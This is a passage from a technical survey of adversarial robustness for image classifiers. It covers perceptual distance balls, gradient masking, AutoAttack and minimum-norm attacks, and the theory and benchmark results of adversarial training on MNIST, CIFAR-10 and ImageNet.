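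Tramèr and colleagues looked for such errors on MNIST. For each test digit, their program found the nearest training image from another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the digit to resemble it. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% agreed on a new label. When the program minimised the number of changed pixels, it succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, changing 26 pixels on average. With l-infinity radii of 0.3 and 0.4, it succeeded on 21% and 37%. Editing by hand at radius 0.4 succeeded on 88% of 50 digits.

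One of their examples turns a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, so the change lies within the l2 radius of 4.5 that Mądry and colleagues used to test their MNIST network.

Robust models did worse than ordinary ones on digits altered so that people read them as different digits. When changing a few pixels led people to give a digit a new label, an undefended network agreed with that label 80% of the time, compared with 27% for a network trained with PGD in an l2 ball of radius 2. Tramèr and colleagues note that these changes exceed the limits used in that network's training, so they don't count as attacks on its defence. The results still show that its insensitivity extends beyond the ball.

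A clearer example is a model with a mathematical proof that it labels at least 87% of test digits correctly under any l-infinity perturbation of up to 0.4. The proof is valid, but it defines the correct label as the label of the unaltered digit. On the 100 automatically altered digits at that radius, the model gave the original test label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits edited by hand, agreement with people fell to 12%.

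A model this insensitive can still score well on the test set because MNIST digits are so uniform. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of bright pixels helps predict whether a digit is an 8, which would hardly be true of handwriting in general. Rotating and shifting the digits during training made robust models agree with people more often, though still less often than an undefended model did.

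The MNIST radii are large compared with those for colour images, but attacks can change what people see in CIFAR-10 images too. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined 2,629 test images that a leading robust model got wrong under a standard suite of l-infinity attacks. Using labels from three people and GPT-4, it classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid. If people would have labelled the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%, so a perfect score isn't a sensible target. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also reports that successful attacks within an l-infinity radius of 8/255 "not infrequently" changed what people saw, but gives no count. Perturbations within that radius can have an l2 norm of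 up to 1.74, so neither result establishes that labels change within an l2 radius of 0.5.

Choosing the radius more carefully can't fully solve this. An l2 ball small enough to exclude every image with a different label may also exclude harmless changes that the classifier still gets wrong, while a larger ball contains some point with a different label. This problem would go away with a distance that Tramèr and colleagues call aligned with human labels, meaning that every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with another label. But finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because we could then keep one labelled example of each class and correctly classify every new image by giving it the label of its nearest example.

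### A ball in perceptual distance

A distance doesn't have to be perfect to improve on l2. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced pixel distance with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares two images by their activations inside a neural network. For each layer, they scale the activations at every position to length 1 and divide by the square root of the number of positions. Joining the results from all layers gives one long vector, φ(x), and the distance is

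d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

This is still an l2 distance, but it applies to features rather than pixels. In pixel space, the set of images within a given perceptual distance has a complicated shape, so both operations of PGD become harder. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the features change as the pixels change. To a first approximation, the best step δ maximises g·δ while keeping the feature change ‖Jδ‖₂ within a limit η:

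δ = η · (JᵀJ)⁻¹g / ‖(J⁺)ᵀg‖₂

Here J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J. If the features were the pixels, J would be the identity matrix and the formula would reduce to the ordinary l2 step. Computing the inverse exactly takes too much computation, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximate both the step and the projection. Their stronger attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), instead subtracts a penalty from the attacker's objective whenever the perceptual distance exceeds the radius.

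In a test of LPIPS distance, people saw two images in succession and said whether they were the same. The test covered seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. The share of "different" answers correlated at 0.94 with average LPIPS distance, and even an untrained network gave a better correlation than l2. These are averages for each attack, so the fit for individual images could be much looser. Among the five attacks that didn't use LPIPS, l2 attacks did the most damage for a given visibility, which is a point in favour of l2.

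They then trained classifiers on a faster version of LPA. Some measured distance with their own features, and others used those of AlexNet, an older image network. The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes. "All five" is the share of images classified correctly under every one of the l2, l-infinity, JPEG-based, spatial and recolouring attacks.

| Training | Clean | l2 attack | All five | LPA |
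|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 81.7 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| l2 | 75.3 | 41.0 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Perceptual, own features | 72.6 | 37.7 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet features | 75.7 | 41.0 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

Perceptual training more than doubled the accuracy against all five attacks without using any of them in training. With AlexNet features, it did not reduce accuracy against the l2 attack. On CIFAR-10, where the l2 radius was 1, the tradeoff was worse. Compared with l2 training, the AlexNet version raised accuracy against the combined attacks from 4.0% to 27.8%, but lowered clean accuracy from 85.0% to 71.6% and accuracy against the l2 attack from 47.8% to 33.3%. The last column of the table shows how far these models are from withstanding the whole perceptual ball.

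*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS of 0.067 for attacks of 8/255, compared with 0.006 for a nearly lossless JPEG copy and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. A harmless crop scores slightly higher than the attack. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the learned weights of the original LPIPS, so their radii are not directly comparable with these figures.

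*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) still measures perturbations in pixel space, but replaces the fixed norm with a measure that depends on the image. For each image, it identifies unsafe directions that lead towards a different label, and scores a perturbation by how far it moves along the worst of them. Two perturbations of the same l2 length can therefore have different scores, and the same perturbation can be harmless on one image and serious on another.

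### Attacks on perceptual distances

Perceptual distances rely on neural networks, which are also vulnerable to PGD. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used sets of three images, each containing a reference and two distorted copies. Everyone asked had chosen the same copy as closer to the reference. Ghildyal and Liu perturbed that copy until the metric ranked it as the farther one. They changed each pixel value by at most about four grey levels and checked by eye that the changes were hard to see.

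Among the rankings where the metric originally agreed with people, PGD reversed 78% for LPIPS with AlexNet features, 88% for LPIPS with features from VGG, another image network, and only 24% for plain l2 distance. l2 holds up better because, by the triangle inequality, adding a perturbation can't change an l2 distance by more than the perturbation's length. LPIPS has no comparably tight limit. But before any attack, LPIPS with AlexNet features agreed with people on 92% of the sets, compared with 80% for l2.

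This attack makes the measured distance between similar images large, so a perceptual ball leaves out some invisible changes. A copy detector would have a more direct problem, since a small perturbation could hide a copy.

Attacks can also bring different images close together under a perceptual metric. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested filters that label a photograph by finding its nearest neighbour in a labelled collection. With DreamSim, a recent metric, the filter recognised 95.6% of sexually explicit images. It recognised 5.4% after the images received l-infinity perturbations of 8/255 designed to move them towards safe images.

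DreamSim chose which of two images was closer to a reference with 96.2% accuracy, but an l2 perturbation of length 3 to the reference reduced this to 0.9%. Earlier attempts at more robust metrics had helped only partly. *R-LPIPS* (2023) applied adversarial training to LPIPS, and its accuracy in the same test fell from 71.6% to 26.9%. The most robust version of LipSim, which limits how fast its features can change, fell from 85.1% to 53.1%.

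Croce and colleagues did better with CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, by adversarially training its image part in an l-infinity ball of radius 4/255. After further training on similarity judgements, their best model fell only from 95.0% to 84.5% under the l2 attack. Even before that step, the robust versions agreed with people more often than the original CLIP did. On a second collection of small, distorted image patches, however, the same model fell from 74.7% to 20.0%. The improvement also came from training in a pixel-norm ball, the kind of constraint that perceptual distance was meant to replace.

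Some researchers now avoid relying on a single measure. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine indices of image quality for its attacks, because the indices can give conflicting results and an optimiser can exploit any one of them.

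## Does the method find the worst point in the ball?

The min-max guarantee holds only if PGD comes close to the worst perturbation in the ball. When it doesn't, an evaluator overestimates robust accuracy and a defender trains the network on perturbations that are too weak.

### Evidence from 100,000 starts

Mądry and colleagues tested the search by running PGD from 100,000 random points in the l-infinity ball around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 test images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for any one image fell in a narrow range, without outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

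The runs reached these similar losses at very different points. Two endpoints were typically about as far apart as two random points in the ball, and their perturbations were almost at right angles. Along the straight line between them, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the perturbations pointed away from the gradient at the original image, so a single gradient step from that image could not have found them.

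From these results, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that relies only on gradients, will do much better than PGD. If they are right, a network that withstands PGD withstands every first-order attack. They compared this guarantee to security in modern cryptography, which covers only attackers with limited computing power. They expected attackers without access to gradients to do worse, since these attackers know less about the network.

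PGD runs can all end at similar losses without finding the global maximum, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher losses could exist. If none of 100,000 runs reaches such a maximum, we can be 95% confident that PGD reaches it from fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points. But a region can be wide and still contain very few random starting points. If we shrink the radius of the ball around an MNIST digit by 2%, its volume falls to about a ten-millionth of the original, so 100,000 random starts would probably all miss the smaller ball. A run that starts outside such a region can still enter it, but only if the gradients lead there.

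Restarts also can't correct a weakness that all the runs share. If the loss is flat over most of the ball and jumps in a few places, nearly every run stops on the flat part with about the same loss. The 2017 experiments covered only l-infinity balls, and a failure of this kind soon appeared in l2 balls.

### The MNIST network under l2 attacks

The l-infinity-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had seemed accurate under l2 PGD even at a radius of 4.5. Later researchers attacked it without gradients. One of their tools was the Boundary Attack, by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, which needs only the predicted label. It starts from an image the network already gets wrong, such as random noise, and makes small random moves that bring it closer to the original, keeping each move only if the network is still wrong.

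In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues ran this and many other attacks on the network that Mądry's group released. The table gives the median l2 distance at which each attack caused an error.

| Attack | Ordinary network | l-infinity-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated l2 gradient steps | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| The same, with numerically estimated gradients | 1.1 | 3.4 |
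| Perturbations made on another network | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Pointwise Attack | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Best attack for each image | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The Pointwise Attack adds black and white specks to an image until the network misclassifies it, then restores as many pixels as it can without undoing the error. Although it was designed to change few pixels rather than to minimise l2 distance, it beat the gradient attack by a wide margin on the l-infinity-trained network. An l2 distance of 4.8 is enough to turn 23 pixels from black to white, whereas 1.4 is slightly too small to turn two. The l-infinity-trained network still had some advantage over the ordinary network, keeping 35% accuracy at a radius of 1.5 under all the l2 attacks combined, compared with 8%.

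Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained their own copy of the l-infinity-trained network and attacked it at an l2 radius of 2. PGD with 100 steps and 40 restarts left it with 78.1% accuracy on 1,000 test digits, and the Carlini-Wagner attack left it with 78.4%. The Boundary Attack reduced its accuracy to 14.0%, and all the l2 attacks together reduced it to 11.3%, close to the 8.5% of an undefended network. They also trained a network on l2 PGD attacks, and it kept 71.8% accuracy under the same combination. An evaluator who used only PGD would have picked the wrong network, because the l2-trained one scored 74.7% against PGD, less than the 78.1% of the l-infinity-trained one.

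In a later version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues accepted that PGD "significantly overestimates" the l2 robustness of their network, and they added a 2,000-step Boundary Attack to their tests.

The Boundary Attack contradicts the expectation that attackers without gradients would do worse, but not the first-order conjecture, which only covers attacks that use gradients. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) reports a result closer to a counterexample, using the Carlini-Wagner attack, a first-order method, on the same network. For one image of a 0, the attack found an error at a distance of 4.4 after 1,000 iterations and at 2.1 after 10,000. Though based on a single image, this suggests that gradient attacks can find at least some of the missed errors if they run for long enough.

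### How the gradients hid the errors

Tramèr and Boneh traced the problem to the network's first layer. A ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Three filters in the first layer had learned to combine a ReLU with a brightness threshold of 0.3 or 0.7. In the network from Mądry's group, one of them computes roughly

ReLU(1.34 · (x − 0.3))

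where x is the brightness of one pixel. The output is 0 for a black pixel and still 0 at a brightness of 0.3, but it rises to 0.94 for a white pixel.

Such filters do defend against the attack used in training. Most MNIST pixels are black or white, and an l-infinity attack of radius 0.3 can't raise a black pixel above 0.3 or lower a white one below 0.7. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that an ordinary network becomes about as robust as the adversarially trained one if each input pixel is first rounded to black or white. Schott and colleagues found a larger difference at the standard radius of 0.3, where the rounding network kept 64% accuracy and the adversarially trained one kept 88%, although the median l-infinity distance to an error was 0.34 for both.

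An l2 attack can concentrate its budget on a few pixels and push them past the threshold of 0.3. PGD doesn't find these changes because the filter's output is flat below that threshold. Its slope at a black pixel is therefore zero, even though brightening the pixel enough would have a large effect. PGD instead follows the gradient from much weaker filters, which points elsewhere. When Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around individual digits, it changed in steps, and the errors found by gradient-free attacks lay at right angles to the direction PGD had taken.

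Numerical gradients are less affected, probably because they compare the loss at two points some distance apart, which can be on opposite sides of the threshold. This would explain why numerical gradients reduced the median distance from 4.8 to 3.4 in tests by Schott and colleagues.

This is a problem for adversarial training as well as evaluation. Under first-order l2 attacks, the l-infinity-trained network had a lower training loss than the network trained on those attacks. When training uses PGD in place of the true maximum, a network can therefore reach a lower loss by hiding the gradient than by becoming robust. The l2-trained network happened to reach a solution that had a higher training loss but was much more robust to other attacks.

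Training on several norms at once did cause gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on whichever of an l1, l2 or l-infinity attack was worst for each digit. At an l2 radius of 2, its accuracy was 75.7% under PGD but 56.0% when all the l2 attacks were tried. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found the same pattern and linked it to the same threshold filters. Its training method produced a network with fewer of these filters, which did better against attacks that use only the predicted label.

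### Gradient masking and how to check for it

Gradient masking occurs when a network has errors inside the ball but its gradients don't lead to them. It was common among early defences. In *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

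"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes three causes of misleading or unusable gradients, each with its own remedy. If a defence includes an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding, the attacker runs the real operation forwards but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If gradients shrink to nothing or grow without limit through a long computation, the attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid that computation.

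An evaluator can look for masking in several ways:

- **Raise the radius.** At an l2 radius of 0.5 × √784 = 14, an attacker can turn any MNIST image uniformly grey. An attack that leaves accuracy well above chance at this radius is failing.
- **Attack without gradients.** If random points, perturbations made on another network or the Boundary Attack cause errors inside a ball where PGD found none, then PGD has missed them. The MNIST network failed this test.
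- **Compare short and long attacks.** Many small steps should do at least as much damage as one large step. If ten times as many steps still reveal many new errors, the original attack was too short.

An attack that fails any of these checks is too weak, but a weak attack can still pass them all. Gradient-free attacks can also miss adversarial examples that PGD finds. On Tramèr and Boneh's undefended network, the Boundary Attack reduced accuracy only to 31.0%, while PGD reduced it to 11.0%, so an evaluator needs both kinds of attack.

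### Auto-PGD and AutoAttack

Many evaluations went wrong because they used a badly chosen step size or loss. In 2020, Croce and Hein published Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, and AutoAttack, which combines Auto-PGD with other attacks. The user chooses only the radius and the number of steps.

Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the ball. Each move combines three quarters of the newly projected step with a quarter of the previous move, which gives the search some momentum. The algorithm reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints, which for a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of the following is true:

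1. The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
2. The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

After halving the step size, the search restarts from the best point it has found. It therefore explores the whole ball at first and later refines a promising area, with steps that can shrink to ε/128.

Auto-PGD can use cross-entropy as its loss, but a defender can make the network so confident that this gradient vanishes, simply by multiplying all the scores by a large constant, which changes no prediction. Croce and Hein therefore added the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where logits are the scores before their conversion to probabilities:

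DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Here z_y is the score of the true label. Suppose the true label scores 8 and the next two labels score 5 and 2. The DLR is −3/6 = −0.5, and it stays −0.5 if every score is multiplied by 100.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, and each one works only on the images that have survived so far:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
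2. Auto-PGD with a targeted version of DLR, aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong labels in turn.
3. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the nearest error by repeatedly treating the boundary between labels as flat.
4. Square Attack, which makes random changes to patches of the image and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error. It uses the scores but no gradients, so it provides some protection against masking.

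### Looking for the nearest error

A minimum-norm attack looks for the shortest perturbation that causes an error, so it needs no fixed radius. If d(x) is the length it finds for image x, the estimated robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of images with d(x) greater than ε, so a single run gives an estimate for every radius. Because d(x) is never shorter than the true minimum, the estimate is never below the true robust accuracy, and further searching can only lower it.

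The Carlini-Wagner attack combines the two aims of a short perturbation and a wrong answer in one formula. In its untargeted form, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(m(x + δ), 0)

where m is the margin, the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. The constant c sets the price of leaving the classifier correct. In the earlier two-pixel example, where the margin starts at 0.3 and falls by 5 per unit of distance, the best δ has length 2.5c until it reaches the boundary at 0.06. If c is below 0.024, the search stops short of the boundary. If c is very large, the second term dominates the gradient and the search makes little effort to keep δ short. The attack therefore tries a series of values and keeps the shortest successful perturbation. It also writes each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searches over w, so every pixel stays between 0 and 1 without clipping. The original code allows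 nine values of c with up to 10,000 steps each, which makes the attack slow.

Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN), which Rony and colleagues published in 2018, avoids this outer search. It uses the gradient to choose the direction of δ and a separate rule to set the length:

1. Take a normalised gradient step, as in l2 PGD.
2. If the classifier was wrong at the previous point, reduce the radius by 5%. If it was right, increase the radius by 5%.
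3. Rescale δ to exactly this radius, clip the pixels and repeat.

PGD doesn't change a perturbation that is already inside the ball, but DDN always moves it to the surface. Suppose δ in the two-pixel example already points in the best direction and the radius is 0.1. The classifier is wrong there, so the radius shrinks, and after ten reductions it is just below 0.06, where the classifier is right again. The radius then goes back and forth across the boundary, and the attack keeps the shortest perturbation that caused an error. DDN usually needs between 100 and 1,000 steps.

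### A 2026 comparison of l2 attacks

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compared AutoAttack with combinations of minimum-norm attacks on 30 robust models, using 1,000 images for each. They counted each forward or backward pass through the network as one query, so a gradient step takes two. For l2, they had six attacks to choose from. A greedy algorithm allocated a total budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, at each step adding whatever improved the results most per query. They used 17 of the models for this allocation and the other 13 for testing.

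At the standard l2 radii, even with 4,000 queries, the combinations lowered robust accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack on all 13 test models. With 12,000, they lowered it by an average of 1.5 percentage points more. The improvement depended strongly on how the models had been trained, as the averages below show. These averages exclude one l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 model whose robust accuracy both methods reduced to zero.

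| Models | l2 radius | Accuracy under AutoAttack | AutoAttack's queries | Accuracy, 4,000 queries | Accuracy, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 CIFAR-10 models, l2-trained | 0.5 | 73.5% | 7,227 | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| 11 CIFAR-10 models, l-infinity-trained | 0.5 | 65.6% | 6,470 | 65.1% | 64.8% |
| 10 ImageNet models, l-infinity-trained | 3 | 16.2% | 1,734 | 14.8% | 14.0% |

On the l2-trained models, two quite different sets of attacks agree almost exactly. This is good evidence that neither misses much, although all four models were among the 17 used to build the combinations. On the l-infinity-trained models, AutoAttack misses errors that the other attacks find. The largest gap is 4.8 points, on one ImageNet model. The MNIST network was also trained in one norm and tested in another, but its gap was more than 60 points, so masking on that scale is not a general feature of l-infinity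 training.

The algorithm's allocation of queries gives a rough ranking of the l2 attacks. Of 12,000 queries, it allocated 6,100 to primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD), 3,000 to an augmented Lagrangian attack called ALMA, and 2,900 to a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD. PDGD and ALMA both develop the Carlini-Wagner idea by adjusting the weight on the error term during a single run. DDN and the other two attacks received none, so they added too little to the rest to justify the queries they would have used, though they might still do well on their own.

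The number of queries AutoAttack uses depends on the model because it stops working on an image once it finds an error. It used about 200 queries per image on a model with no l2 robustness and 7,566 on the most robust one. The minimum-norm combinations always use their full query budget, so they use more queries than AutoAttack on most of the ImageNet models. However, they give the accuracy at every radius, whereas AutoAttack needs a new run for each one. The choice of radius affects how models rank. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l2 radius, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places.

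All the attacks in these combinations use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that such attacks can't reliably evaluate defences that mask gradients. An evaluator who suspects masking still needs to add a gradient-free method such as Square Attack or the Boundary Attack.

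## How well can a classifier be defended across the whole ball?

One step of adversarial training on a batch of images goes like this:

1. Hold the network's parameters fixed and run PGD from a random start in the ball around each image.
2. Replace each image with its perturbed copy and keep the original label.
3. Compute the gradient of the average loss on these copies with respect to the parameters, and move the parameters a small distance against it.

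Each batch needs new perturbations because the previous update changed the network. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per image. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, and the parameter update needs one more of each, so training takes about eight times the usual computation.

The two-pixel classifier from earlier shows the effect of one update. Its margin is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3.6, the image is (0.5, 0.6) and the radius is 0.1. The worst perturbation, (−0.06, −0.08), lowers the margin from 0.3 to −0.2. One gradient step on the cross-entropy loss at the perturbed image, with a learning rate of 0.3, changes the margin to about 3.07x₁ + 4.09x₂ − 3.44. The lowest margin in the ball is now 0.04, so the classifier labels every point in the ball correctly. The same step on the original image would have left the lowest margin just below zero.

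### Danskin's theorem

The update treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the parameters and moves when they change. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, gives conditions under which this is legitimate. Let g(θ, δ) be the loss on one image, and let

φ(θ) = max over δ in S of g(θ, δ)

Suppose that S is compact (for an l2 ball, this just means that it includes its edge), that g is differentiable in θ for every δ, and that the gradient ∇θ g varies continuously with both θ and δ. Then φ has a slope in every direction h, and that slope is

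φ′(θ; h) = max over δ* of h · ∇θ g(θ, δ*)

where δ* ranges over all the perturbations that reach the maximum. If only one perturbation does, φ is differentiable and its gradient is simply ∇θ g(θ, δ*), the gradient that adversarial training uses.

The movement of δ* can be ignored because δ* already maximizes the loss within the ball. If δ* lies inside the ball, a tiny shift leaves the loss unchanged to a first approximation. If it lies on the edge, the loss can rise only in directions that leave the ball, which the constraint forbids.

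Real networks don't meet these conditions, because a ReLU has a kink at zero where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues reply that the kinks take up no volume and that training will practically never land on one.

A more serious problem is that PGD may return a local maximum instead of the global one. Mądry and colleagues answer that each local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region, so the update still helps against an attacker confined to that region. This gives no protection in the rest of the ball, where gradient-free attacks found errors in their MNIST network. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply when the search is inexact, but notes that adversarial training works well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

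### When two perturbations tie

Mądry and colleagues also drew a stronger conclusion from the theorem, that a step against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss, provided the gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. Mądry and colleagues had shown that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, and inferred that moving the opposite way lowers it. This inference fails when several perturbations tie for the maximum.

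A small example shows how. Suppose two perturbations of an image both cause a loss of 1, and that the losses depend on two parameters as follows:

- Under δ₁, the loss is 1 + 2θ₁ + θ₂.
- Under δ₂, the loss is 1 − θ₁ + θ₂.

Both parameters start at zero. If PGD returns δ₁, a descent step of 0.1 times the gradient of the loss under δ₁ moves the parameters to (−0.2, −0.1). The loss under δ₁ falls to 0.5, but the loss under δ₂ rises to 1.1, which raises the worst-case loss. A shorter step also raises the loss under δ₂, though by less, and training on δ₂ instead raises the loss under δ₁. Lowering θ₂ alone would reduce both losses.

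*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes the flaw to relying on a single adversarial example, since making the model less sensitive to one can leave it more sensitive to others. Exact ties in loss between adversarial examples are probably rare in a real network. But when Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points, the runs ended far apart at nearly equal losses, so near-ties are common. A training step of ordinary length could easily change which example has the highest loss.

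Latorre and colleagues propose collecting several perturbations and stepping against a weighted average of their gradients, with the weights chosen to lower the worst case fastest. In the example, the weights are one third for δ₁ and two thirds for δ₂, which cancels the change in θ₁. On CIFAR-10, the method made robustness rise faster early in training. However, PGD training gave better results for networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, a standard way of rescaling activations. Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

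Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that alternating between attack and update may never converge, even for a linear classifier. In the version they studied, the attacker and the classifier take turns making their best reply to each other. A robust solution exists in this setting and is the game's only pure equilibrium, but taking turns may not lead to it.

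Another problem is the surrogate loss, the smooth quantity that training uses in place of the error rate, as Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. With more than two labels, the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy may not cause an error. Suppose one perturbation leaves the true label with a probability of 0.40 and spreads the rest evenly over nine other labels. The loss is 0.92, but the classifier is still right. Another perturbation gives the true label 0.45 and a single wrong label 0.55. The loss is only 0.80, but the classifier is wrong. Of these two, even a perfect search for the highest loss would choose the first, which does not cause an error.

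Robey and colleagues also mention robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps improving on the training images while it falls on new ones.

### What adversarial training achieved in 2017

On MNIST, the network trained by Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under their hardest attack at an l-infinity radius of 0.3. Their CIFAR-10 results, at an l-infinity radius of 8/255, were much weaker. The table gives accuracy in percent for two networks, one with layers ten times as wide as the other's.

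| Network | Training | Clean | One-step attack | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Ordinary | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| Wide | One-step | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The network trained on one-step attacks did better on images attacked that way than on clean ones, but failed completely against PGD. One-step attacks produce such a narrow range of perturbations that the network can learn to recognise them. Mądry and colleagues found that at smaller radii, where the loss is nearly linear, one-step perturbations were close enough to those from PGD to be useful for training.

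Going from the simple to the wide network also helped, raising the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy by about eight points and its robust accuracy by two. Mądry and colleagues explain that a boundary separating whole balls has to be more complicated than one separating only their centres.

PGD training could fail altogether on very small networks. The smallest one tested on MNIST had two filters in its first layer and four in its second. Ordinary training made it accurate, but PGD training made it predict the same digit for every image. The min-max objective probably favours this outcome when a network lacks the capacity to be both accurate and robust. A network that ignores its input and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3 under every perturbation, whereas an accurate but fragile network can have a far higher worst-case loss.

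### The state of l2 defence on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust models with AutoAttack and ranks them by the lowest robust accuracy that AutoAttack or any other attack has produced for each. It also lists clean accuracy, but not what the same network would score without adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added that comparison for 184 of the leaderboard's 186 models, leaving out two l-infinity models for CIFAR-10. The last column below is the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, between the robust models and ordinary models of the same or a similar design. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

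| Images | Norm and radius | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Difference in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.5 |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.5 |

The l2 models do best on every measure, but Bunzel points out that an l2 radius of 0.5 is a weaker threat than an l-infinity radius of 8/255. The table therefore doesn't show that l2 attacks are easier to resist in general.

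The 3.5-point figure is also approximate. For 11 of the 20 l2 models, Bunzel found no published clean accuracy for the same design and used a related one. The other nine lose 4.0 points on average. Individual differences range from a loss of 8.0 points to a gain of 0.4. Some leading robust models also learn from millions of synthetic images that the ordinary models in the comparison did not have, so the loss could be larger with equal data. The l2 models average 7.7 points below the best ordinary classifier of any design, which scores 99.5%.

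The model with the highest l2 score in Bunzel's survey uses MeanSparse and has a clean accuracy of 95.51% and a robust accuracy of 87.28%. Developers insert the MeanSparse operation into a network after adversarial training. It removes small variations of the activations around their average, on the theory that attacks depend on these variations more than ordinary classification does.

The 87.28% may be too high, because removing small variations also removes gradients that PGD needs, much as rounding does. On RobustBench's l-infinity board for CIFAR-10, a MeanSparse model scored 75.28% under standard AutoAttack. An attack that replaced the operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse. On the CIFAR-100 board, accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, again below the original network's 42.66%.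 If the l2 result falls in the same way, the best robust accuracy is closer to the roughly 85% that *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2023) reported.

The newest robust model in Bunzel's survey dates from 2024, and later work is hard to add to the ranking. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tests a network of simulated oscillators at an l2 radius of 0.5, using up to 100 PGD steps and five restarts. The oscillators start in random states, so the main evaluation uses a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over many random draws. According to the paper, its results are not directly comparable with RobustBench's.

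### Is the loss of clean accuracy inherent?

Every image that a classifier gets wrong without an attack also counts as an error under attack. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues therefore split robust error into ordinary errors and "boundary" errors, which occur on images that the classifier gets right until they are perturbed. The 20 l2 models have an average robust error of 23.6%, made up of 8.2% ordinary errors and 15.4% boundary errors. There is a trade-off if reducing boundary errors adds ordinary ones.

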